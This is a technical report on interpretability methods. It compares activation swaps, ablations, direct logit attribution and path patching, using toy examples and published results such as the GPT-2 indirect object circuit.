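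Sufficiency also depends on later components, which still respond to the restored activation. Li and colleagues therefore treat recovery as an effect of a replacement within the full model, and do not infer that the restored heads could produce the behaviour alone. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, similarly describes a head that helps trigger refusals as partly sufficient but reliant on later heads to strengthen its signal.

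A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it, because corrupting a component that serves many tasks will harm this one too. To correct for this, *Slaying the Hydra* subtracts the average share of performance lost on other tasks from the share lost on the target behaviour. In Qwen3-1.7B, the heads selected by one gradient-based ranking were about as necessary as those selected by the best methods on four of five tasks. On three of the five, their corrected score was negative, meaning that removing them harmed other tasks more, on average, than the target task.

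Average scores can also hide whether a component is both necessary and sufficient on the same examples. If it is necessary but not sufficient on half of the examples, and sufficient but not necessary on the other half, both averages are 0.5, even though it is never both on any single example. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each example a pass or a fail on both tests. In one experiment, the model had to name a country's capital, and the intervention acted on the part of its activations that represented the country. The intervention recovered about 85% of the answers, but only 15% of the examples passed both tests.

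### Scores below zero, above one and close to zero

The formulas allow scores below 0 or above 1, even though the scores are called shares. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses the sufficiency formula and interprets a negative value as a sign that the restored activation works against the correct answer. A negative necessity score means that the model does better with the corrupted activation. In the indirect object circuit, the two heads that lower the correct name's logit have negative sufficiency. Restoring one of them lowers the logit difference by 0.8, and restoring the other lowers it by 1.6.

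A high score for a set of components is hard to judge when the model also has negative components, which lower the logit difference. Suppose some heads add 8 to the logit difference and others subtract 4, so the model's total is 4. A set that includes half of the positive contribution and none of the negative contribution also totals 4, so it gets a perfect score even though most of the circuit is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an unsolved problem.

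Scores can exceed 1 for several reasons. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tests whether the features behind a model's answer also appear in its written reasoning. Restoring only the shared features recovered 1.05 times the original answer probability on average, probably because the restored state lacked other features that had interfered with the answer. Redundancy can also push a score above 1. In a worked case from *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), the output is 1 unit short of flipping, and several components each add 1.5 when swapped. Swapping any one of them flips the output, although ablating any one does not.

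Researchers can choose whether overshooting should count in a component's favour. Li and colleagues penalize it by measuring how far the swap's effect is from the target effect, dividing that distance by the target effect, and subtracting the result from 1. If the target effect is 2 logits and the swap produces 3, the ordinary score is 1.5, while theirs is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, the same as for a swap that produces 1 logit. A negative score on their scale means that the swap left the output further from the target than no swap would have, either because the effect went the wrong way or because it was more than twice the target effect.

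A score near zero can still reflect a real effect. Frank studied a head in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B that had a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34% over 120 pairs of prompts. If the head had no effect, each pair's result would be as likely to be negative as positive, so Frank randomly flipped the signs of the results 10,000 times. The product of the two scores was never as high as it was in the real data. The effect is small, but the test shows that it is not noise.

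### The same words for different calculations

Papers share the terms "necessity" and "sufficiency" but calculate the scores differently. Frank and *Slaying the Hydra* use swaps for both scores. Many others measure necessity by ablation, which replaces the activation with a fixed value, such as zero or an average. They include Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), who study subject-verb agreement in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, and *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), which studies decisions based on patients' notes. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), which studies a model of protein sequences, uses ablation for both scores.

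| Source | Necessity test | Sufficiency test |
|---|---|---|
| Frank; *Slaying the Hydra* | Corrupted activation into the clean run | Clean activation into the corrupted run |
| Yao and colleagues | Average activation into the base run | Source activation into the base run |
| Li and colleagues | Zero the head's output | Average activation from the opposite condition, in both directions |
| *Characterize Then Distill* | Average over the note | Activations copied into another patient's note |
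| *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* | Ablate the chosen features | Restore only those features to a zeroed state |
| *Retrieval and competition* | Zero one component | Zero everything except the proposed circuit |

When ablation measures necessity and a swap measures sufficiency, the difference between the scores no longer equals the interaction. If a component's activation is 10 on the clean prompt and 9 on the corrupted one, a swap changes it by 1 and zeroing changes it by 10. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* shows that, without further assumptions, neither intervention's effect bounds the other's. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, calls the effect of noising "necessity" and the effect of zero ablation "component-removal effect".

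The denominators also differ. *Characterize Then Distill* divides by the model's clean preference for one decision over another, so a necessity of 1 means the preference has disappeared, and a score above 1 means the decision has flipped. In this report's formula, a necessity of 1 means the output has moved all the way to its corrupted value.

Yao and colleagues use both denominators. Their pairs are prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". The model preferred the correct verb by an average of 3.48 for both kinds of prompt. They divide the ablation effect by 3.48 and the swap effect by the full gap of 6.96 between the two kinds. Their final circuit's similar scores, 78% necessity and 83% sufficiency, therefore represent shifts of 2.7 and 5.8.

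Their pairs also make the two tests hard to tell apart. They run the model on the singular prompt, insert the component's plural activation, and call the result sufficiency, because the component is enough to produce the plural verb. The formula is the same as the necessity formula above, with the singular prompt as clean and the plural one as corrupted. *Slaying the Hydra*, which also has a subject-verb agreement task, calls this swap a test of necessity, because it measures how much of the preference for the singular verb is lost.

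Both descriptions are correct, since every loss for "is" relative to "are" is a gain for "are" relative to "is". Neither prompt is cleaner than the other. If researchers test every pair in both orders and average the results, the two formulas must give the same number, because noising in one order is denoising in the other. This average cannot distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate. The distinction between noising and denoising is clear when one prompt elicits a behaviour and the other does not.

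Some studies test only necessity or only sufficiency. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which compares agreement across languages, restores each head's clean output in the corrupted run and measures how much the clean answer's logit rises. This tests only sufficiency, so a head that matters only in combination with others could score near zero.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The scores apply to sets of components as well as single ones, but researchers usually judge whole circuits by faithfulness and completeness. A circuit is faithful if the behaviour survives when the experimenter corrupts everything outside it. *Slaying the Hydra* measures this as the share of the gap that remains, so a perfect score is 1. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the model's performance and the circuit's, so their perfect score was 0.

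Faithfulness resembles the sufficiency of the circuit, and *Retrieval and competition* calls its version of the test by that name, but the two tests run the model differently. In a sufficiency swap, the circuit's components receive the activations they had when the whole model ran on the clean prompt. In a faithfulness test, the model runs on the clean prompt with everything outside the circuit corrupted, and the circuit's components must compute their activations from what is left. This is a harder test of whether the circuit can do the job by itself. Yao and colleagues chose sufficiency anyway because it is difficult to define what should count as outside a single component.

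A circuit is complete if it leaves out nothing that matters. Wang and colleagues required the circuit and the full model to behave alike when any subset of the circuit's components is removed from both. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them. Later work, including that of Chen and colleagues, often uses a simpler test, which measures the necessity of the circuit as a whole. Researchers remove the entire circuit from the model, which should destroy the behaviour if the circuit is complete.

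Faithfulness and the simpler test of completeness can favour different circuits. Chen and colleagues consider a circuit whose output is the sum of an AND gate with inputs A1 and A2 and an OR gate with inputs A3 and A4. The clean output is 2 and the corrupted output is 0.

| Circuit | Output with only the circuit clean | Faithfulness | Output with only the circuit corrupted | Necessity of the circuit |
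|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| All four | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first circuit, which needs both AND inputs but only one OR input, is the smallest kind that is fully faithful. The second, which needs both OR inputs but only one AND input, is the smallest kind whose removal destroys the behaviour. It also fails the stricter test of Wang and colleagues. When A3 is removed, the full model still gives 2, while the circuit gives 1. A search that rewards small, faithful circuits will drop one of the OR inputs, and which one may depend on the search order.

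The two measures also differ for the indirect object circuit. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted its 26 heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, and corrupting all 144 lowered it by 3.68. Relative to that 3.68 drop, the circuit has a necessity of 1.29 and a faithfulness of 0.61. The other heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but they shift the output toward the wrong name when it is corrupted, so corrupting them as well recovers about 1.1 logits.

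## How a swap differs from ablation

Swaps and ablations both disrupt a component's usual signal, but they leave different information in place, so they can give the same component very different scores.

### What each replacement removes and keeps

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call an ablation "total" if the replacement value is statistically independent of the prompt. A matched swap is only a partial ablation, because the source prompt shares most of its content with the base prompt.

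| Replacement | What it removes | What remains in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component's whole output | Nothing |
| Mean over a dataset | Whatever varies across the dataset | Whatever is constant across it |
| Activation from a random other prompt | What is specific to the current prompt | Whatever all the prompts share, plus details of the other prompt |
| Optimised constant | Whatever varies across the dataset | The fixed value that does the least damage |
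| Activation from a matched source | The details that differ between the two prompts | Everything the two prompts share |

In a made-up example of indirect object identification, one head supplies the logits of both names. It adds 5 to each because a name should come next, then adds 2 to the correct name and subtracts 2 from the other. The example treats all other tokens as one token with a logit of 4. The correct answer is "Mary". Mean ablation uses the head's average output over prompts whose answer is equally often "Mary" and "John", while the swap uses its output on a matched prompt whose answer is "John".

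| Replacement | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Probability of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 4 | 93.6% | 1.7% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 0 | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Matched source | 3 | 7 | −4 | 1.7% | 93.6% |

Zeroing the head's output and replacing it with its average both reduce the logit difference to 0, but zeroing also removes the model's tendency to produce a name. Only the swap makes the model answer "John". Swapping in the head's output from a random prompt in the same dataset would leave the answer unchanged half the time and reverse it the other half.

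Ablation tests whether a component matters for anything in the task, while a matched swap tests whether it carries the detail that differs between the prompts. The swap also lets us predict which answer should replace the original. General damage to the model can lower the logit of "Mary", but it gives no particular reason for "John" to become the answer.

Ablation can cause very unspecific damage. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, then zeroed them. With one method of finding circuits, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks contained largely the same MLP blocks. Zeroing showed that these blocks matter but revealed little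 about what they do for any particular task.

### The reference set decides what an average erases

Wang and colleagues tried zeroing components of the indirect object circuit and got noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and zeroing removes that offset along with the information about the prompt. They therefore replaced activations with averages, which would remove information about which name a head is outputting but preserve the fact that it is outputting a name.

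The average depends on the prompts used to compute it. Every indirect object prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over such prompts would still carry the signal that some name occurs twice, and the model could use this signal even with the relevant head supposedly removed. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". These prompts keep the sentence structure but repeat no name, so their average doesn't carry the signal.

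They also computed a separate average for each sentence template. The word at a given position may be a subject in one template and a verb in another, so averaging across templates would blur grammatical information that they wanted to preserve. The reference set thus has the same role in mean ablation as the corrupted prompt has in a swap, since the ablation doesn't test the effect of information that stays constant across the set.

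### When later layers receive conflicting information

Replacing a component's activation can reduce performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing gives those layers misleading information. They may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or respond erratically to a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

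Suppose a head identifies the landmark in "The Colosseum is in". If a swap replaces its output with one from a recipe, later layers receive information about cooking from this head and about a landmark from the others. If the replacement comes from "The Louvre is in", the signals match in language, sentence structure and the need for a location, and conflict only over the landmark. Li and Janson think matched sources are popular mainly because they reduce this conflict.

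Optimal ablation aims to measure the effect of deleting a component with as little spoofing as possible. It replaces the component's activation with one constant for all prompts, chosen to minimise the average difference between the ablated model's predictions and the full model's. Gradient descent finds this constant, starting from the component's mean activation. In theory, no total ablation can have a lower expected loss. Replacing the activation with a random value amounts to drawing a constant on each run, so the expected loss is an average over constants and cannot be lower than the loss from the best one.

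On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson compared the damage from each method across heads and MLP blocks.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from this replacement, median component | Rank correlation with matched swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over three-name prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
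| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched three-name prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

The optimal constant contains no more information about the individual prompt than zero does, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from zeroing to spoofing. For the median component, this extra damage is about eight ninths of the total damage from zeroing. Matched swaps do nearly the same amount of damage as optimal ablation and rank components similarly. But when Li and Janson replaced everything outside a circuit, matched swaps did much more damage than optimal constants, even though a matched source still contains some information about the prompt, so swaps must spoof later layers too.

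Swapping part of one natural activation into another can produce an unnatural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, consider activations with two coordinates that fill a disc of radius *r* around a centre. Suppose the source lies at (*r*, 0) from the centre and the base at (0, *r*). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, about 1.41*r* from the centre. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce unnatural activations for any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. The same arithmetic applies if each coordinate is the output of a different head, so a swap can combine two outputs that each occur naturally but never occur together.

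A departure from natural activations is harmless if it does not affect later layers. It is a problem if it activates a route that the model does not use on ordinary prompts, because the swap can then produce the predicted answer through that route. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in methods that edit directions in activation space, where normally unused routes are a particular concern.

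### How much the scores depend on the replacement

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect object circuit. They measured faithfulness as the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit retains. Wang and colleagues' original method gives 87%. It averages the outputs of whole heads over three-name prompts and distinguishes the token positions at which each head belongs to the circuit. Changing one detail at a time moved the score:

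| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Replace individual connections instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use one three-name prompt instead of the average | Lower |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Using a single prompt instead of an average had a statistically significant effect when Miller and colleagues replaced whole heads, but not when they replaced connections. One likely reason is spoofing, since a single prompt supplies three specific names that an average would blur. They found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits, and argue that researchers using a different test might have included different connections and so described a different algorithm.

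In a network compiled from a known program, swapping and zeroing can give different results without either test being wrong. The program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies an attention head with only the token positions, which are the same for every input. A swap therefore leaves them unchanged, and the connection appears irrelevant. Zeroing the connection removes the positions, and the network fails. An earlier benchmark had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and given lower scores to three search methods that used or approximated swaps. When Miller and colleagues instead took the circuit required under swaps as correct, and adapted all three methods to work on connections, each recovered it perfectly. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

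Later studies have found the same dependence in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) swapped in corrupted activations to locate circuits that complete Python documentation. When mean ablation replaced the swaps, accuracy was 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 for one in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits that stayed accurate under other replacements generally kept most of the model's connections, so there were fewer left to replace.

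The choice between a swap and ablation can also affect conclusions about what a circuit does. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a repeated sequence, and extracted separate circuits for common and rare tokens. They took the connections shared by all the circuits and added those found for only one frequency band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy on that band by 76 percentage points when the rest of the model received corrupted activations. The gain was 14 points under mean ablation and less than 1 under zero ablation, which reduced the larger models to near chance.

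With corrupted activations, the added connections also helped their own band 1.6 to 2.9 points more than they helped the others, a small but significant advantage. This advantage was not significant under mean ablation and largely vanished under zero ablation, so Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the replacement method. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because in the three largest models the advantage was larger under mean ablation, at about 5 to 7 points, but too variable to reach significance. Zero ablation also left so little accuracy that a difference would have been hard to detect.

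Zeroing everything outside a set of heads can also make the set seem more important than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, compared its circuits with other groups of heads. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, one comparison group preserved the most accuracy on several languages when all other heads were zeroed. Yet removing that group did much less harm than removing the circuit. Its high score may therefore reflect redundancy, or the zeroing of other heads that had interfered with the answer.

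In some experiments, the choice of replacement does not change the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave a model worked examples of addition in which every answer was one too high. Disabling a group of heads lowered accuracy on this altered task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, an average or an activation specific to each example. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, and their conclusions did not change. Agreement across replacements is good evidence that a result does not come from one method's side effects.

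### Removal and recovery by the same heads

In their symbol-counting experiment, Li and colleagues applied ablation and swaps to the same sets of heads. Each prompt to Pythia-410M contained 200 symbols, a mixture of B and C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to choose "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. They use "count effect" to mean how much the logit difference between the two words changes between prompts with 50 Bs and prompts with 150 Bs.

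The experiments used four orderings. FRONT places all the Bs first and BACK places all the Cs first. INTERLEAVE alternates the symbols until one runs out, and RANDOM shuffles them. All interventions changed the heads' outputs only at the final position of the prompt.

The removal test zeroed the chosen heads' outputs in both conditions. The removal score is 1 minus the ratio of the remaining count effect's size to the original's. The recovery test replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from the opposite condition and measured how close the shift in answer preference came to the full count effect, with a penalty for overshooting. The recovery score averages the results of moving from few Bs to many and from many to few.

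The removal score is narrower than an ordinary ablation score because a head's contribution to the logit difference cancels out if it is the same in both conditions. But zeroing the heads can still reduce the count effect by disrupting later layers, so a high removal score does not show that the heads carry the count. Recovery tests whether the heads carry the count by checking if their activations move the answer in the predicted direction.

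Li and colleagues first ranked all 384 heads by sensitivity, meaning how much each head's direct contribution to the answer changed with the count. They tested the top 192 individually and kept the 48 with the best average of removal and recovery. From these they built a set by repeatedly adding the head that most improved the set's average score. They stopped when removal reached 0.85 and recovery 0.70, or at 12 heads. For comparison, they took the same number of heads from the top of the sensitivity ranking, and drew random heads from the same layers.

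| Ordering | Count effect (logits) | Heads | Joint score: removal / recovery | Sensitivity: removal / recovery | Random heads: removal / recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 0.239 | 1 | 0.906 / 0.974 | 0.920 / 0.960 | 0.020 / 0.048 |
| BACK | 1.965 | 12 | 0.655 / 0.759 | 0.704 / 0.648 | 0.043 / 0.075 |
| INTERLEAVE | 1.659 | 3 | 0.916 / 0.914 | 0.934 / 0.831 | 0.061 / 0.051 |
| RANDOM | 3.184 | about 7 | 0.866 / 0.823 | 0.895 / 0.716 | 0.069 / 0.061 |

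In the BACK ordering, the heads chosen by sensitivity removed more of the count effect, while those chosen by the joint score recovered more of it. Neither set met both thresholds. The joint set's scores were still rising at the 12-head limit, so that limit may have excluded some relevant heads. Both sets did far better than random heads, though Li and colleagues measured recovery for random heads only when moving activations from the many-B condition to the few-B condition. The joint set scored 0.765 in that direction.

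The trade-off also appeared when the weight given to each test during selection changed. Averaged over the four orderings, selecting for removal alone gave scores of 0.890 for removal and 0.645 for recovery, while selecting for recovery alone gave 0.725 for removal and 0.895 for recovery. Of all the heads in either the removal-only set or the set chosen by the balanced score, an average of 58% were in both. The equivalent figure for the recovery-only sets was 65%. A researcher who used only one of the tests would therefore have reported a somewhat different circuit.

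A separate run at higher numerical precision kept each set of heads fixed and tested eight combinations of replacements, including zeros, averages, activations from individual prompts, and random values with the same statistics as real activations. The lowest scores for removal and recovery were 0.52 and 0.57 for BACK, and 0.81 and 0.84 for FRONT. The heads always had a clear effect, but its size depended on the replacement, especially in the ordering that needed the most heads.

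Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads matter for a task with correct answers. The model read 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. It was correct 77.2% of the time. Zeroing eight heads chosen only on symbol prompts with yes/no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. The drop was 0.8 points for random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen on the reports task itself. Both tasks used yes/no answers, so some of the 8.2-point drop may come from heads that help produce "yes" or "no" rather than weigh evidence.

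The joint method differs from the sensitivity ranking in both its score and its search procedure, so the experiment does not show which difference improved recovery. Three of the four orderings, including BACK, have only one possible prompt for each count, so repeated runs cannot show how much the scores would vary across prompts.

### When ablation is the better test

Ablation is often the only option when no matched source exists. Li and Janson note that researchers have mostly used swaps on simple tasks where a small change of wording turns the behaviour off. No such change exists for broad abilities, such as predicting ordinary web text. Even where a matched source is possible, researchers have to design it for each task and decide which information is relevant. Ablation with a mean or an optimised constant needs only a collection of prompts.

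Ablation is also better for finding components that both prompts in a matched pair need. In the prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, for example, it can reveal the role of a component that recognises a request for a country, either by zeroing the component's output or by replacing it with an average over unrelated text. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation partly for this reason, and reports that it gives much more complete circuits than swaps do. The paper also acknowledges that an average can push the model into unnatural states and removes variation that the model may need.

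The choice of ablation depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the indirect object circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name next. Mean ablation suits researchers who take it as given that the model will predict a name and want to explain how it selects between the names. Zero ablation also directly tests the effect of deleting a head to make a model smaller, because the smaller model will have the same spoofing.

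## Components that direct logit attribution misses

Swaps and ablations need a separate run of the model for each component. Direct logit attribution takes far less compute because it scores every component from one ordinary run, measuring how much each component's own output directly raises the logit of one answer token relative to another. But it leaves out the effect of that output on later components, so a component that matters only through later ones can score zero.

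### How attribution divides up the logit difference

At the position where the model predicts the next token, the final residual stream *r* is a sum:

*r* = embedding + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

Each *c* is the output of one component. The model normalises this sum before it computes the logits. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. The unembedding matrix holds one direction per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of the normalised stream with its direction. The difference between two logits therefore depends on the difference between two directions. For "Mary" and "John", call this difference *d*, and let it absorb the mean subtraction and the learned scale, which are both linear. Then:

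logit difference = (*r* · *d*)/σ + constant

Because *r* is a sum, the first term splits into one part for each component. Component *i* contributes (*c*ᵢ · *d*)/σ, which is its direct logit attribution. An attention block's output is a sum over heads, and an MLP block's output is a sum over neurons plus a bias, so the same formula works for single heads and neurons.

The constant comes from LayerNorm's learned shift. According to TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability library, the shift raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary" on any prompt in GPT-2 small. The tutorial uses two versions of each prompt, one with each name as the correct answer, so the constant cancels in the average. Over its eight prompts, projecting the final stream onto *d* gives an average of 3.552, the same as the model's actual average logit difference.

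Attributions add up in logits but not in probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible and a component adds 2 to the logit difference. If the difference was 0 before, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If it was 4, the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%. *IG-Lens* (2026) instead integrates the gradient of the probability along a path from each layer's residual stream to the next, which gives layer contributions that add up exactly to the total change in probability.

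A related technique, the logit lens, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. With σ held fixed, the change in its output from one layer to the next equals the attribution of the layer in between. On the indirect object prompts, the logit lens does not distinguish the right name from the wrong one before layer 7 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0). Almost all of the logit difference appears at the attention block of layer 9, and the difference then shrinks in the last two layers.

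Earlier layers may still contribute to the task. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models worked examples that followed a hidden rule, such as an arithmetic operation. Probes could decode the rule in early to middle layers, but the logit lens gave it almost no probability there, and its probability rose sharply only in late layers. The logit lens can only detect information that already lies along the directions of the output tokens.

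### What the normalisation step hides

The formula treats σ as fixed, but removing a component changes σ and so rescales the contributions of the others. As a simplified example, suppose normalisation divides the stream by its length, and the answer direction is the first of two coordinates. One neuron writes (0, 4) and all other components together write (3, 0). The stream is then (3, 4), its length is 5, and the normalised score for the answer is 3/5 = 0.6. The neuron's attribution is zero because it writes nothing along the first coordinate, but removing it would reduce the length to 3 and raise the score to 1.

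Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared direct logit attribution with each head's true direct effect on the correct next token's logit. They computed the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalising again. In GPT-2 small, over 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, attribution's average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They then replaced LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation with division by a constant and fine-tuned the model to work without normalisation. This reduced the error to exactly zero.

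Some neurons act almost entirely through the LayerNorm scale σ. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP block of GPT-2 medium, which have large weights but change all logits by about the same amount. Such a change cancels out of any logit difference, so their attribution to it is close to zero. Replacing each neuron's activation with its mean still made the model's predictions worse, but it had no effect in the version of the model without normalisation.

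These tests removed outputs completely. A matched swap usually changes the length of the residual stream vector much less, so normalisation probably explains less of the disagreement between attribution and swaps. Most of that disagreement comes from later heads and MLP blocks.

### A head that writes at right angles to the answer

In a toy model without normalisation, the residual stream has two coordinates, and the logit difference equals the first. Head A runs first and writes only to the second coordinate, at right angles to the answer direction. Head B runs later, doubles the second coordinate, and writes the result to the first. Head A writes (0, 2) on the clean prompt and (0, 0) on the corrupted prompt.

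| Run | Output of A | Output of B | Final stream | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 2) | (4, 0) | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Corrupted | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Clean with A corrupted | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Clean with B corrupted | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Corrupted with A restored | (0, 2) | (4, 0) | (4, 2) | 4 |

On the clean run, attribution gives head A a score of 0 and head B a score of 4. Swapping A gives it a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 1. Keeping only the head with the highest attribution score would therefore find B but miss A, which B depends on.

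Swap scores alone don't show which head writes the answer, because B also scores 1 on both measures. The two swap effects add up to 8, twice the total, because the same signal passes through both heads and the sum counts it twice. The attributions add up to 4, as they should. Comparing the two methods shows how the heads are arranged, since a head with a large swap effect and no attribution must act through a later component.

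### Tracing the indirect object circuit back from the logits

The heads of GPT-2 small behave much like A and B, and attribution alone shows only their direct effects on the logits. On the tutorial's prompts, heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 have the largest positive attributions. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 have large negative attributions, and the layer 10 head alone raises the probability of the wrong name relative to the right one by a factor of about seven.

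Swapping whole head outputs between prompts that differ in the second subject reveals two more groups of heads that matter, three in layers 7 and 8 and three in layers 3, 5 and 6. Zhang and Nanda detected the same three heads in layers 7 and 8 with all three output measures they used when they replaced the repeated name.

The tutorial then swaps parts of each head separately. For the heads in layers 7 and 8, swapping the value vectors accounts for the effect, so these heads matter because of the information they copy. The earlier and later heads matter because of where they attend, since swapping their attention patterns accounts for their effect. This suggests that the middle heads send information that determines where the late heads attend, but swapping a head's whole output doesn't establish which route that information takes.

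Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test such routes. It measures the influence of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, which can be another head's query, key or value vector, or the final residual stream. They used an ordinary indirect object prompt as the base and the same sentence with three unrelated names as the source. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store all the activations.
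2. Run it on the base again, giving the sender its output from the source. Hold every other attention head at its stored base output, but recompute the MLP blocks and the normalisation steps.
3. Record the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the model on the base once more. Overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and compute everything after it as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified base run, and average over many pairs. Wang and colleagues used more than 200.

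Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through one of them. In the two-head example, path patching from A to the final stream has no effect, because B stays at its clean output. Path patching from A to B lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0.

Path patching counts a head's effect as direct even when it passes through MLP blocks, whereas direct logit attribution does not. If an MLP block converted an early head's output into a higher logit for "Mary", the head would have a direct effect under path patching but no direct logit attribution. The difference matters little for this task, since GPT-2 small can still do it when any single MLP block after the first is removed.

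Wang and colleagues started at the logits and repeated the procedure, using the heads from each step as receivers for the next:

| Receiver | Heads with large effects | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | Three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Final residual stream | Two negative name mover heads in layers 10 and 11 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
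| Name movers' queries | Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| S-inhibition heads' values | Two duplicate token heads and two induction heads | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads' keys | Two previous token heads | Mark each position with the token before it |

To check the role of the name mover heads, Wang and colleagues compared how much each head attends to a name with how far its output points in that name's direction, and found a correlation above 0.81. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the team passed the residual stream at a name's position through a head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

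"Interpretability in the Wild" takes the name movers' queries as the next receivers by elimination. The heads' value matrices already seemed to copy whatever token the heads attended to. Their keys at the correct name's position seemed unlikely to hold much information about the task, because that name comes early in the sentence. The queries are computed at the final "to", after the model has processed the repeated name.

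The four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, the repeated name) attend mostly from the final position to the second occurrence of that name. When Wang and colleagues path-patched all four heads into the name movers' queries at once, the name movers attended less to the correct name and more to the first occurrence of the repeated one. The S-inhibition heads help the model predict the correct name by changing where later heads attend, so they don't have to raise that name's logit directly.

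In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues measured how much depends on the four heads by replacing the heads' whole outputs and letting the change propagate through all later paths. They built source prompts that separately varied the position signal, which indicates where the repeated name first occurred, and the token signal, which indicates which name it is.

| Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference | Drop |
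|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 | – |
| Original | Random name | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Original | Inverted | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| Inverted | Original | −0.99 | 4.54 |
| Inverted | Random name | −1.96 | 5.51 |
| Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | 6.71 |

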